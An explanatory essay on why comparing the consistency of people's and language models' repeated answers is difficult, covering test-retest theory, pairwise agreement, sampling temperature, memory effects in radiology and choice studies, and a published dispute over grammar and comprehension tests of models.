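# Why it is hard to compare the consistency of people and AI models

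## What a fair comparison of consistency requires

Consistency is how often a person or an AI model gives the same answer when asked the same question again, or a question with the same meaning. Neither people nor models are perfectly consistent. A voter may favour a policy in March and oppose it in April without learning anything new about it, and a language model (a program that generates text in reply to text) may pick option A once and option B the next time. Researchers have practical reasons to ask which varies more. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), for instance, examines whether models could replace the human participants in psychology studies. Replacing people with models would distort such studies if the models' answers varied much more or much less than people's.

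The standard way to measure consistency in people is the test-retest method, in which a researcher gives the same respondents the same questions on two occasions and compares the answers. Running this procedure on a model takes a few lines of code, but the results are hard to compare with those from people, because a person remembers some of the first occasion during the second and a model need not. Psychologists recognized this memory problem decades before language models existed. They never solved it in practice, but they worked out what an ideal repeat would look like.

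### Mr. Brown and the true score

The theory behind mental tests began in astronomy. An astronomer who measures a planet's position many times gets slightly different readings and takes their average, since accidental errors fall about equally on either side of the real position. Borsboom (2005), in *True scores*, dates the move into psychology to a paper that Francis Edgeworth presented in 1888. Edgeworth used the example of marking student essays. He treated the average judgement of competent critics as the true judgement, and each critic's departure from it as an error. This led to the equation that psychologists still teach: observed score = true score + error.

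People remember earlier questions, learn from them, get tired and become familiar with the material, so a second answer depends partly on the first. An average over many repeats therefore doesn't mean what it means in astronomy, where measuring a planet doesn't affect the next measurement. In 1959 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld proposed a thought experiment that avoids this problem, and *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (Lord and Novick, 1968) built it into the foundations of test theory. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain so that he keeps no trace of the exchange, and asks again, repeating this many times. Mr. Brown has no settled view, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no, and at the end the interviewer works out the proportion of each.

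Suppose Mr. Brown says yes in 80 percent of the repeats. His answer distribution for this question, meaning the probability that he gives each possible answer, is then 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no. (Lord and Novick call this a "propensity distribution".) His true score is the mean of that distribution, which is 0.8 if yes counts as 1 and no as 0.

Despite its name, a true score need not be correct, and it need not be an opinion the person holds deep down. Borsboom's *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* gives the example of a test that detects Alzheimer's disease in 80 percent of the patients who have it. If the diagnosis is scored 1 for "has the disease" and 0 for "does not", a patient who certainly has the disease gets a true score of 0.8, although the right answer is 1.

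The true score also gives too little information to measure consistency, which requires the whole distribution of answers. Two people might rate a statement from 1 to 5, with one always answering 3 and the other answering 1 half of the time and 5 the other half. Both have a true score of 3, but the first never changes her answer, while the second gives different answers in half of all pairs of repeats.

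Nobody can carry out the experiment on Mr. Brown, and Lord and Novick did not claim that anyone could. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) explains what it does for the theory. Statisticians commonly read a probability as a long-run frequency. For example, a coin has probability one half of landing heads if about half of a very long series of independent tosses land heads. On this reading, the probability that Mr. Brown says yes requires a long series of independent answers from him, and no such series exists. The thought experiment supplies an imaginary one by having him brainwashed between answers. Borsboom and colleagues call it a "semantic bridge" because it connects the abstract rules of probability to something a reader can picture. It does not provide evidence that the theory is right.

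Lord and Novick's definition of the true score as the mean has a drawback. The errors then average zero by arithmetic, so no data could show otherwise. In astronomy, by contrast, the claim that errors cancel out over many measurements is an assumption about the world, and it could be false.

Borsboom also asks what is supposed to differ between one of Mr. Brown's repeats and the next. If nothing differs, the variation has to come from some randomness inside Mr. Brown himself, which Borsboom finds mysterious. If everything may differ, the repeats include Mr. Brown in the jungle, under water or turned into somebody else, and few people would call the resulting differences random error. The remaining option is to let some things differ, such as a headache or the noise of children playing nearby, and hold the rest fixed. But then someone must choose which things may differ, and that choice decides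 in advance what counts as error. The choice matters in practice when one of the respondents is a machine.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. If the answer is a single token, "yes" or "no", the answer distribution is the pair of probabilities at that position. If the model writes several paragraphs of reasoning first, the probability of a final "yes" is the combined probability of all the texts that would end in "yes". There are too many of these texts to add up their probabilities, so researchers estimate the distribution from many runs. A run is one answer, or one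 set of answers, from a model started afresh.

Starting afresh is easy because most of these systems keep nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide for its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, which means that to continue a conversation, a program must send the whole conversation again each time. Sending only the question is therefore a reset, because the model's input then contains none of its earlier answers. A reset can be incomplete, for example if the program uses a feature Anthropic is testing that stores the conversation on its own servers. The guide also notes that the earlier turns need not have come from Claude, so an experimenter can give a model a "memory" of answers it never gave.

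In this sense, a researcher can put a model through Mr. Brown's experiment. Answering a question does not change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its probabilities, so the model is the same for the thousandth request as for the first. The researcher can also send a thousand requests at once, which is closer to a variant that Borsboom takes from the psychologist William Rozeboom, in which an interviewer makes many replicas of one person and tests each of them.

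When a model is tested repeatedly, the input can be identical every time, and the variation comes from the random draw of tokens. Nobody knows how to hold everything fixed for a person, so any real retest also picks up changes in mood, sleep, the news and whatever else happened in the meantime. Resetting a model a thousand times in one afternoon and interviewing a person twice, a fortnight apart, both yield a figure for consistency, but very different things vary between the repeats.

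### Pairwise agreement

The measure of consistency that follows most directly from an answer distribution is pairwise agreement, the chance that two answers to the same question, each drawn independently from that distribution, are identical. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that both draws give the first answer is p₁ × p₁, the chance that both give the second is p₂ × p₂, and the total is

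pairwise agreement = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

For Mr. Brown this comes to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. He gives the same answer in 68 percent of pairs and changes it in 32 percent. This is lower than many people expect from someone who says yes four times out of five. A Mr. Green who says no four times out of five also scores 0.68, because the measure doesn't depend on which answer is more common.

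The formula's lowest possible value depends on the number of options. A respondent who picks at random scores 0.5 with two options and 0.2 with five. A yes/no questionnaire will therefore tend to make any respondent look more consistent than a five-point scale would.

The formula also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, which the brainwashing was meant to ensure. Suppose that Mr. Brown keeps his memory, recalls and repeats his first answer half of the time, and otherwise answers afresh. His observed agreement becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84. A reset model with the same answer distribution would still score 0.68. Someone who compared the two figures would conclude that Mr. Brown is more consistent, although the whole gap comes from memory.

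On the model's side there is a complication with no human counterpart, a setting known as temperature. It sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, by raising each to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling them so that they add up to 1. Here is what it does to a model that would answer like Mr. Brown at temperature 1:

| Temperature | Probability of yes | Probability of no | Pairwise agreement |
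|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the likeliest token) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

A model's answers to the same question can fall almost anywhere between random and perfectly consistent, depending on sampling settings such as temperature. Its consistency is therefore well defined only for stated settings. On many recent models, experimenters can no longer choose these settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and the related sampling settings. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a table with the remark that reasoning models generally accept none. Researchers can test such models only as the provider has configured them.

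The top row of the table also describes an ideal case. At temperature 0, the sampling procedure always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical text, but in practice they often do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to changes in server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with traffic, affects that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and all the text after it can then change too.

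tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) relays the company's count for one model, Qwen3-235B: 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. After the engineers made the order of the additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 came out identical. It would be easy to read too much into the 80. The texts first diverged at around the 103rd token, so an answer in the opening words would have been the same every time, and two texts that differ in wording may well reach the same conclusion. For a questionnaire with one-word answers this source of variation is probably small next to the effect of temperature, though it does mean that a single run at temperature 0 cannot establish perfect consistency.

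### Agreement and correlation

Much of the research on people reports the correlation between the first and second test rather than agreement, which measures whether respondents gave the same answer both times. Correlation measures whether the respondents who scored high the first time also scored high the second time, so it can be perfect even if every respondent changed their answer.

Suppose three people rate their sociability from 1 to 5. They first answer 1, 2 and 3, and a month later 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1 because the order and spacing have not changed, but the agreement is 0 because nobody repeated an answer. In a second example, twenty people answer a yes/no question twice. Eighteen say yes both times, one switches from yes to no, and one switches from no to yes. The agreement is 90 percent, but the correlation is about −0.05 because the one person who said no at first was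 not the one who said no later.

Borsboom points out that retest correlations show whether the ordering of people is stable, but don't distinguish people who stayed the same from people who all moved by the same amount. Reliability, a related notion, also depends on a group. It is the variance of true scores across people divided by the variance of observed scores. A single respondent has only one true score, so the true-score variance is zero. By this definition, the reliability of a test for one person is therefore zero, however steady that person may be.

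Researchers who test a single model have no group of respondents to rank, so they have to correlate across questions or use another statistic. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests given to language models, describes work that judges stability by correlations, standard deviations, or changes in average scores. In one experiment it covers, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a personality questionnaire over a two-week period, and its average scores showed no statistically significant change. But an average can stay the same when many answers change, for example if ten answers go from 2 to 4 and ten others go from 4 to 2. The model was also updated during the two weeks, so the test compared two related versions rather than one version with itself. The result is useful, but it isn't the same kind of evidence as a human retest correlation.

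### What has to match

A comparison between people and models is fair, then, to the extent that it equates four things.

1. The conditions of the repeat should match: how long the gap is, what the respondent keeps from the first occasion, and what else may change in between. Test theory offers no help in choosing the gap, as Borsboom points out, and a day, a month and a year can each give a different result.

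2. Both sides should face the same perturbations, which are changes to a question or instruction that are meant to leave its meaning, or the right answer, unchanged. A person who reads an identical question twice has an easier task than a model that gets a reworded one.

3. The number of answers behind each figure should be equal, or the analysis should correct for the difference. Large samples from a model are quick and cheap to collect, as *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* notes, whereas a human participant in a retest typically answers each question twice.

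4. The unit of comparison, meaning what counts as one respondent, should be the same kind of thing on both sides. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, separate the task of simulating one individual from that of simulating a representative sample of people, and the two call for different human benchmarks: one person's answers differ only through within-person variation (changes in what that person says from one time to another), while a sample's answers also differ through between-person variation (differences between the typical answers of different people).

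## How people are asked the same question twice

Researchers cannot erase a person's memory between interviews, so they look for conditions in which it matters less. They wait until people have forgotten, hide the repeated question among others, or use material that nobody could memorise. Some instead ask different questions of the same kind. These methods are older than language models, and they all leave some doubt about how much the first test affected the second.

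### What memory does to the figures

Repeating half of his answers from memory raised Mr. Brown's agreement from 0.68 to 0.84. In general, if someone recalls and repeats a share m of the answers and answers the rest afresh, then

observed agreement = m + (1 − m) × memory-free agreement

If agreement without memory is 0.68, observed agreement is 0.71 when m is 0.1, 0.76 when m is 0.25, and 0.92 when m is 0.75.

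Memory also narrows the gaps between people's consistency scores. Suppose that, without relying on memory, Ms. White's agreement with her earlier answers would be 0.90 and Mr. Brown's with his would be 0.68. If both repeat half of their answers from memory, their scores rise to 0.95 and 0.84, and the gap shrinks from 22 points to 11.

A researcher who knew m could reverse the calculation by subtracting m from the observed figure and dividing by 1 − m. But m is hard to measure, because people who say they recognise a question may not recall their answer, or may recall it and choose not to repeat it.

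The formula also assumes that people remember all questions equally well. If people always answer half of a questionnaire the same way and answer the other half as if tossing a coin, memory-free agreement is 1 for the first half, 0.5 for the second and 0.75 overall. If they remember half of their answers, spread evenly across the two halves, observed agreement is 0.875. If they remember only their answers to the first half, it stays at 0.75, and if they remember only their answers to the second, it rises to 1.

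### Waiting until people forget

Hospitals often need to know whether doctors read images as well on a new display as on the old one. Researchers usually have the same doctor read the same images on both, with a washout period in between to let the doctor forget the first reading. Charles Metz advised in 1989 that this period should be as long as possible, which gives researchers little guidance when planning a study. *Memory Effects and Experimental Design* (Haygood and Evans, 2018) reviews later experiments that tested what radiologists remember.

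In most of these experiments, radiologists look at a set of X-rays and later sort a mixture of old and new ones by whether they have seen them before, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. In *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?* (Evans, Marom and colleagues, 2016), the radiologists saw each X-ray for three seconds and were told to memorise it. In *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations* (Ryan, Haygood and colleagues, 2011), they instead judged the position of a tube in the chest on the first viewing. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), they filled in diagnostic reports and were not told that a memory test would follow.

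| Study | Gap | Images | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | None | Chest | 65% |
| Evans and colleagues | None | Bones and joints | 72% |
| Fink and colleagues | 35 hours (median) | Chest, with later X-rays of the same patients as repeats | 65% |
| Ryan and colleagues | 1 to 3 days | Chest | 67% |
| Evans and colleagues | 50 days (mean) | Bones and joints | 50% |

Radiologists are poor at recognising X-rays even straight away, although in the experiment by Evans and colleagues they recognised photographs of everyday scenes, such as beaches and cities, with 85 percent accuracy. After seven weeks, radiologists could only guess which X-rays they had seen. They were also rarely certain after short gaps. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, they marked an average of 2.5 of the twenty repeats at one centre and 4.9 at the other as "definitely included".

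These results give a rough estimate of m. In the study by Fink and colleagues, radiologists claimed to remember 50.0 percent of the patients they had seen and 20.2 percent of those they had not. If they also claimed to remember 20.2 percent of the patients they had seen but forgotten, then they truly recognised about 37 percent of the repeats. A reader whose agreement would be 0.68 without memory, and who repeated the earlier answer for every patient they recognised, would score about 0.80. The true effect could be smaller, because recognising a patient need not bring back the diagnosis, or larger, because an identical image should be easier to recognise than a later X-ray of the same patient.

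After much longer gaps, people almost never consciously recognize a repeated case. Hardesty and colleagues (2005) gave four radiologists 33 mammograms. Between them, the four had read 28 of these in the clinic two to three years earlier. According to Haygood and Evans, the radiologists correctly recognized only one case, and the one who recognized it gave a different opinion from the first time.

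*Consistency of response and image recognition, pulmonary nodules* (2014) describes a test of whether doctors who recognise an image are more likely to repeat their earlier reading. Thirteen radiologists looked for nodules in 40 chest X-rays and, a few days later, in a second set of 40, half of which were repeats. Readings of recognised images were slightly more consistent in one of six analyses (p = 0.04), and the other five showed no significant relation. This is weak evidence that recognition matters, but comparing recognised with unrecognised images doesn't rule out an effect of memory, because an earlier reading might influence a doctor who doesn't recognise the image.

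That seems to have happened to two readers in a study by Kallergi, which Haygood and Evans recount. The readers assessed scans of thyroid-cancer patients, first without and then with an additional high-resolution scan. Kallergi had planned a gap between the two readings, but while she was away they did the second within two days of the first. They told her they remembered nothing. She had them repeat the second reading a month later, and the new results differed significantly from both earlier sets, which had resembled each other. The finding is fragile because there were only two readers, but it suggests that asking people what they recognise can lead researchers to underestimate the effect of memory.

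Pathologists face the same problem when they check whether a slide scanner can replace the microscope. *Validation of digital microscopy* describes washout periods from a few days to many months, and a common rule is at least two weeks. (A retest of 1,052 people, which researchers later compared with simulations of the same people, also used a two-week gap.) Campbell and colleagues found that three pathologists still recognised 40 percent of repeated cases after two weeks and 31 percent after four. But diagnoses from glass slides and from screens agreed in 93.2 percent of cases in studies with gaps of two to eight weeks, and in 93.3 percent in studies with longer gaps. Those averages come from different studies with different cases, so the length of the gap could still have a modest effect.

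Haygood and Evans conclude that a gap of three or four weeks between readings is probably enough and that more than seven weeks is probably unnecessary. They consider the gap less important than counterbalancing, in which half of the readers start with one display and half with the other, so that memory gives neither display an advantage. Counterbalancing works for comparing two displays but not for measuring consistency itself, because memory raises agreement whichever display comes first.

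No single gap between readings works for every image, either. Haygood, a radiologist, describes reopening normal chest X-rays she had finished seconds before and dictating a second report without noticing. But she immediately recognised an image from four years earlier, in which a tumour had visibly widened the channel for an artery in the patient's forearm.

### Hiding the repeat among other questions

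People forget many ordinary questions within minutes if enough similar ones follow. Amos Tversky relied on this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), a study of whether people's choices form a consistent order. He made up five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The chance of winning was shown as a shaded sector of a disc, without a number, so neighbouring gambles looked almost the same. Eight students each chose between the gambles in all ten possible pairs, twenty times per pair, over five weekly sessions. Tversky mixed in other, similar gambles to make the students' earlier choices harder to remember.

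Twenty answers per question are far more than a retest normally provides, and they let a researcher estimate a person's answer distribution. For example, if a student picks the first gamble 14 times out of 20, the estimate is 0.7 and pairwise agreement is about 0.58. This calculation assumes the choices are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change during the experiment.

Michael Birnbaum challenged that assumption in *A Statistical Test of Independence in Choice Data with Small Samples* (2012). He reanalysed a later version of Tversky's experiment by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in which each participant had also answered every question twenty times. Birnbaum counted how many choices differed between each pair of rounds. If the answers were independent, rounds far apart should differ no more than neighbouring ones. He found that distant rounds did differ more for a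 number of participants, as one would expect if their preferences changed during the experiment.

As an extreme case, suppose a person answers the same question yes ten times in a row and then no ten times. The estimated probability of each answer is 0.5, as it would be for a fair coin. But 18 of the 19 pairs of neighbouring answers match, while answers ten places apart never do. The person changed their mind only once, which the proportions alone don't show.

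Changes of mind can even make a person seem to hold preferences they never held. Suppose someone ranks three gambles from best to worst as A, B, C in a third of the sessions, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. Overall, they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, even though the person had a sensible order in every session.

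Cha, Choi and colleagues replied in 2013 that Birnbaum's tests have unknown false-positive rates and that his results did not replicate within the same participants, so it's still disputed how strongly independence failed in those data. Researchers can still guard against the problem by recording the time of each answer and reporting agreement separately for short and long gaps. Filler questions may hide that a question is a repeat, but they don't stop a person's views or strategy from changing between repeats.

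### Repeating patterns of noise

Perception researchers can use random noise, such as the hiss of an untuned radio or the static on an old television, which is almost impossible to memorise. In *Consistency of Auditory Detection Judgments* (1964), David Green tested how consistently listeners detected a faint tone when he played them the same recorded noise again. Arthur Burgess and Brian Colborne used visual noise in *Visual Signal Detection. IV. Observer Inconsistency* (1988). Presenting the same noise twice is called the double-pass method.

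1. The researcher generates hundreds of noise patterns, adds a faint target to some of them, and stores them all.
2. An observer judges for each pattern whether the target is there.
3. The observer then judges the same patterns a second time, usually without knowing that they are repeats.
4. The researcher counts how often the two judgements of a pattern match, and works out how much randomness in the observer would produce that figure.

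The last step requires a model of the observer, in which each pattern gives an impression of how strongly the target is present and the observer says yes if that impression exceeds some threshold. The impression is the sum of a part that comes from the pattern, including its random noise (the external noise), and a part that comes from the observer's senses and brain (the internal noise). The first part is the same on both passes, while the second is different each time. When there is little internal noise, the patterns almost completely determine the answers, so the two passes agree. As internal noise increases, agreement falls toward the level expected by chance.

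The calculation is simplest for patterns without a target, when the observer says yes to half of them and both kinds of noise follow a bell curve. Let k be the standard deviation of the internal noise divided by that of the external noise. The correlation between the two impressions of a pattern is then ρ = 1/(1 + k²), and the chance that the answers match is

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

with the arcsine in radians.

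| Internal noise relative to external noise (k) | Correlation between impressions (ρ) | Agreement between passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The researcher uses the table to estimate an observer's internal noise from how often the observer's two answers match. If they match on 67 percent of the patterns, the internal noise is about equal to the noise in the patterns.

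When some patterns contain a target, researchers must also account for accuracy, because high agreement may only mean that the task was easy. Someone who is right 95 percent of the time on each pass will give the same answer both times for at least 90 percent of the patterns. Researchers therefore look for the combination of target strength and internal noise that fits both accuracy and agreement.

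Burgess and Colborne found that internal noise grows with the noise in the image. In *How Inherently Noisy Is Human Sensory Processing?* (2010), Peter Neri reviewed estimates from many such experiments and found that internal noise was typically of the same order of magnitude as external noise. Internal noise is similar to the random sampling of tokens in a language model because both make the answer vary when the input is the same.

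This method comes closer than any other in use to Mr. Brown's erased memory. The second pass can follow within minutes, which also limits changes in mood or knowledge. But the observer may get tired or become more willing to say yes, and such drift counts as internal noise in the simple model. The method also depends on the patterns being meaningless, so it doesn't suit opinion questions, which people can recognise the second time if they understood them the first.

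### Asking different questions instead

A researcher can avoid repeating questions by checking whether a person's answers to one set of questions predict their answers to another set of the same kind. *Too Categorical to be Human*, which compares how people and language models judge emotional situations, includes such a check. Its 72 American participants each rated 30 short scenarios drawn from a pool of 270. For each one, they imagined being in the situation and feeling a named emotion, then answered 17 questions, such as how pleasant the situation was, on a scale from 1 to 11.

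The participants agreed only modestly with one another, which could mean that they answered carelessly or that they saw the scenarios differently. To find out, the researchers randomly split each person's scenarios into two halves. Differences between people in one half correlated at 0.66 with the differences in the other, so a participant who found situations more unpleasant than others did in one half, for example, would tend to do so in the other. Carelessness alone would have produced a correlation near zero.

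This split-half stability avoids the memory problem, since nobody sees a scenario twice. But it doesn't measure whether people give the same answer to the same question. Someone who habitually rates everything two points higher than other people would count as stable even if their rating of a given scenario varied by a point or two from day to day.

The split-half correlation also depends on the number of questions, because averaging removes some of the randomness. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, if two single items correlate at 0.11, the averages of two sets of fifteen such items correlate at about 0.65. So a respondent whose individual answers are quite unpredictable can still have a high split-half correlation, and a split-half correlation of 0.66 is not equivalent to a pairwise agreement of 0.66.

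The result also depends on what the researcher splits. *Too Categorical to be Human* reports a second correlation, of 0.91, between the average ratings of two random halves of the participants. This correlation measures how well groups reproduce each other's averages, and it can be high even when individuals differ a lot.

### When the first answer changes the second

Answering a question can affect a person's later answers even after they forget being asked. Suppose a man has never thought about a proposed tax and is equally likely to say yes or no. Once he has answered, he adopts the answer as his opinion, and a month later he gives it again with probability 0.9, although he has forgotten the interview. If the interviewer could restore him to his state before the first question, his two answers would match with probability 0.5. Waiting longer before asking again doesn't solve this, because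 he keeps the opinion after forgetting the interview.

The effect is also hard to spot in averages. If a thousand people like Mr. Grey take part, about half say yes the first time and about half say yes the second time, as a fresh group would. The first interview can also make people less consistent, for instance if it leads someone to read about the tax and change their mind.

*On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018) explains free-choice experiments, in which psychologists have tried to measure how choosing affects later preferences. In a typical version, a person ranks 15 household objects, chooses between the two they ranked seventh and ninth, and then ranks all 15 again. In the second ranking, the chosen object tends to move up and the rejected one down. For about five decades, psychologists took this as evidence that people adjust their preferences to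 fit their choices.

Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that the same shift can appear when nobody's preferences change. In a simplified example, suppose half of a group truly prefer a toaster to a hairdryer, the other half prefer the hairdryer, and everyone names their true favourite 80 percent of the time. Of the people who name the toaster first, 76 percent of those who then choose it again name it on a third occasion, compared with only 50 percent of those who choose the hairdryer. This gap arises because the second choice is further evidence of what each person already preferred, though it looks as if choosing changed their preferences.

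To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen added a control group that ranked the objects twice before making the choice. A choice can't influence rankings that came before it, so any shift in this group is due to noise. The usual group, which chose between the two rankings, shifted only slightly more than the control group, which is weak support for the idea that choosing changes preferences.

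Selinger and Tapp show that a control group isn't strictly necessary. If everyone chooses between the same two objects, fixed in advance, and nobody's preferences change, the average shift should be zero. The two rankings are then independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the expected shift. But swapping them also reverses the sign of the expected shift, so it must be zero. The proof relies on the independence that Birnbaum questioned.

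### Which questions each method suits

Washout periods suit tasks with plenty of similar-looking cases, such as routine X-rays or tissue slides. Hidden repeats suit short questions that people don't care much about, such as choices between nearly identical gambles. The double-pass method is used only to study perception. Split halves suit habits of judgement that show up across many questions, such as a tendency to rate situations as unpleasant.

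A striking moral dilemma is hard to disguise when it is asked again. One example is whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that would otherwise kill five people. People will recognize this question however many filler questions come in between, and many will still remember it months later, along with their answer and how they justified it. If the researcher replaces the tram with a boat and the push with a lever, someone may answer differently because they think pushing a man is worse than pulling a lever, which is a moral distinction rather than an inconsistency.

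A long case file, such as a court dossier or a patient's full psychiatric history, may take hours to read, so a researcher can't present it twenty times or hide it among a hundred others. Haygood and Evans note that people remember images better the longer they look at them, and that experts notice unusual details that can help them remember. An expert spends a long time with a dossier, which contains many such details. The expert might forget the case after several years, but by then the expert has more experience, and the law or the diagnostic criteria may have changed.

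None of this prevents researchers from testing a model that starts afresh each time. For dilemmas and case files, they can therefore measure the model's consistency without the influence of memory, but they have no equivalent measurement for people.

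## Grammar and comprehension questions repeated to people and models

Between 2023 and 2026, two groups of researchers argued in print over how well language models know English, and part of the dispute was about consistency. One group had asked people and models the same questions up to ten times each and reported that people answered much more consistently. The models tested are now long out of date, but the argument about what the repeats measured is still relevant because later comparisons face the same problems.

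### Ten judgements of one sentence

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, used 80 English sentences, half of them grammatical, with ten sentences for each of eight features of grammar, such as the order of adverbs. They asked two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early version of ChatGPT, all OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Each model received every sentence ten times, in random order and at default settings.

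Eighty people answered the same question by pressing one of two keys. Each person saw only ten of the sentences, all testing the same feature. Each sentence appeared ten times, and the session also included ten attention checks. The median session lasted 9.22 minutes, or about five seconds per sentence, with the same sentence coming back roughly every 50 seconds.

The study measures instability by counting oscillations and deviations. An oscillation is an answer that differs from the previous answer to the same sentence. The number of deviations is how many times the less common answer appears among the ten answers to a sentence. For example, five yeses followed by five noes contain one oscillation and five deviations, while answers that alternate between yes and no contain nine oscillations and five deviations.

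For the three models together, the chance of an oscillation was about 22 percent, and the less common answer appeared 1.84 times in ten on average. Davinci2 did worst on ungrammatical sentences, where its previous answer didn't predict its next one. Davinci3 was the steadiest, but it said yes to 89 percent of all questions, and Dentella and colleagues warn that this bias toward yes probably explains its stability. A respondent that said yes at random 89 percent of the time would agree with itself in 81 percent of pairs.

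The article reports the stability of people's answers in plots and regression coefficients, not as percentages. People and models did not differ significantly on grammatical sentences, but the models changed their answers more often than people did on ungrammatical ones.

How often the models switch answers depends on the temperature setting. A model that switches 22 percent of the time on a sentence gives one answer with a probability of about 0.87 and the other with a probability of about 0.13. Halving the temperature would change these to 0.98 and 0.02 and reduce the switching rate to 4 percent, without improving the model's knowledge of grammar. Dentella and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that randomness in a reliable model should affect only the phrasing of an answer, never its truth. That is a fair standard for a product, but when the answer is a single word, yes or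 no, random variation in the wording changes the answer itself.

### Stability or recall

Unlike the models, people became more consistent as the session went on. The coefficients imply that a person's odds of switching answers fell by about 70 percent between the second and tenth presentations of a sentence. Someone who switched 10 percent of the time at the second presentation would switch about 3 percent of the time at the tenth. The analysis found no significant difference between people and models at the first presentation, but this is weak evidence that they started out equally consistent. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and it is an extrapolation because a first answer has no earlier answer to differ from.

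A person who remembers their last answer would produce this pattern, and 50 seconds is a short time to forget one of only ten sentences. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because people's accuracy also rose, and repeating a wrong first answer from memory would not have raised it. Some people evidently worked out a hard sentence after several looks and then kept to their conclusion. The researchers count this in people's favour, which is reasonable for a study of linguistic ability. But as a measure of consistency, it is a poor match for Mr. Brown's experiment, in which he would have to work out the sentence from scratch every time.

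The design also helped people by showing each of them sentences about a single feature of grammar, so working out one rule could settle several sentences at once, whereas the models received all eight features mixed together. The researchers also excluded 14 people who failed at least one attention check, but did not screen the models. The checks were two easy sentences shown five times each, so the exclusions removed some people for being inconsistent.

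The main text doesn't state whether the models started afresh for each question, but the results suggest that some did not. Davinci2 became less accurate over the ten repeats, and the trend in accuracy differed significantly between the three models. If a model starts afresh for each question, its accuracy should change only by chance or because the company changed the model between repeats.

*Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (2024) avoided this uncertainty by opening a new session for every sentence and running each item 50 times. In earlier projects, ChatGPT had occasionally lost track of the instructions partway through a session, which can also make a model inconsistent if it isn't reset.

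### Three answers to a comprehension puzzle

Judging grammar is an unusual task, so the group turned to questions about meaning. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024), Dentella, Günther and colleagues gave seven models and 400 people short puzzles. For example, they had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy after reading that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". The researchers asked each question three times and counted the answers as stable only if all three matched. In one setting the models had to answer in a single word, and in the other they could write at any length.

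The study's coefficients imply the following figures for a typical question and respondent. Pairwise agreement can be calculated exactly from the share of stable sets, because one pair in three still matches when a set of yes/no answers isn't unanimous.

| Respondents | Setting | Stable sets of three | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One word | 90% | 0.94 |
| Models | One word | 80% | 0.86 |
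| People | Open length | 91% | 0.94 |
| Models | Open length | 71% | 0.81 |

So people changed at least one answer in about one set in ten, which is more often than the article suggests when it says their answers "almost never change". Among the models, Google's Bard kept the same answer in an average of 66 percent of sets across both settings, compared with 80 percent for its successor Gemini and 83 percent for Falcon, an open model. Gemini often repeated the same wrong answer, so its consistency was not a sign of understanding.

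Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, call it "unilluminating" to compare the reliability of people and models by repeating questions. They argue that people's stability depends on motivation, fatigue and what they learn from earlier examples, while a model's depends largely on temperature. They also infer from the models' replies that the models still had earlier questions in their input. A model might then take a repeated question as a hint that its last answer was wrong. People can draw the same inference, but in an online experiment that repeats everything, they probably realise that a computer is generating the questions.

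The hint explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it on these models by running them again with a reset. The earlier grammar study gives it little support. A model that always treated a repeated question as a correction would switch between yes and no nearly 100 percent of the time, but the observed rate was about 22 percent. A weaker tendency could still have raised the rate somewhat.

Recall probably matters less here than in the grammar study. If people who remembered none of their earlier answers were only as consistent as the models in the one-word setting, the participants would have had to repeat about half of their answers from memory to reach the agreement they showed. That would have been difficult because, judging by the size of the dataset, each person answered about twenty puzzles, which had similar wording and reused a small set of names. Still, recall could easily explain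 part of the gap, and so could having already solved each puzzle once.

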